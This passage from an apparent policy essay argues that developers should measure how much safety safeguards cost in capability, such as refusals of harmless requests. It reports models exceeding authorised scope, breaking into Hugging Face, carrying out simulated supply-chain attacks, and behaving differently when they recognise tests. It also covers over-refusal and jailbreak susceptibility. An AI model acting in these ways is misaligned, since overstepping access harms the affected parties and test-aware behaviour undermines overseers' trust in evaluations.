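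Sales staff and customers will complain about a clumsy safeguard whether or not the developer measures the loss it causes, and without figures the developer can't tell a serious loss from a few memorable anecdotes. Measurement can also save a safeguard by showing where to improve it. In the worked example, steering only on flagged prompts keeps most of the extra protection and avoids over nine tenths of the extra refusals of safe prompts. A sensible rule would be that a measured loss can justify replacing a safeguard with one that meets the same minimum, but never removing it without a replacement. Someone outside the product team should have to approve any change to the minimum.

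The last objection is that tests miss real use, so passing them gives false confidence. Two tests can even rank the same models differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test prompted by the July 2026 incident in which the company's models broke into the developer platform Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in production, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in a simulation. The tests used different tasks, so both results can be correct, but a developer who had run only the first would have judged GPT-6 Astra much more favourably.

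Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi concludes that similar scores on alignment tests now mean the situation is getting worse. That would be hard to prove from the scores alone. Even so, a good result from a model that recognises tests is weaker evidence than the same result from one that doesn't.

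These limits do not make an untested release safer, but they are a reason to treat a pass as permission for the next stage only. They are also a reason to give bad results more weight than good ones, since a 20-point loss is a real problem for someone, while a test that finds no loss may have measured the wrong things.

### What OpenAI's own process asks for

A developer can have strict rules on safeguards without requiring anyone to measure how those safeguards affect capability. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI listed six improvements to its process. It would explicitly approve behaviour before each launch, sometimes add an early testing phase for volunteers, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its existing tests, check more closely whether models follow its published principles, and tell users more about each update, including known limitations. None of these requires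 the company to compare a model with and without a particular safeguard.

OpenAI tests mathematics and coding before a launch, so it would probably notice a large overall loss. But each update combines many changes, and a gain from better training data could hide a loss from stricter refusals. OpenAI also tests many of the changes separately before combining them, and that is the natural time to record how each one affects capability. The GPT-4o update shows why it would also have to measure the combination.

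OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks, rates how dangerous a model's abilities could be, and OpenAI strengthens its safeguards when a model reaches the higher levels. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can have adequate safeguards whether they turn away ten legitimate security researchers or ten thousand. A law or code of practice that required only proof that safeguards work would also fail to account for the legitimate users turned away.

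Such a figure would be useful for the GPT-6.2 release. According to the system card, OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that the models had become easier to jailbreak. A developer making such a change should publish how many more harmless requests the model now refuses in each field, alongside the improvement in jailbreak resistance. Biologists and security researchers could then see how the change affects them, and the developer would have a baseline for the next adjustment.
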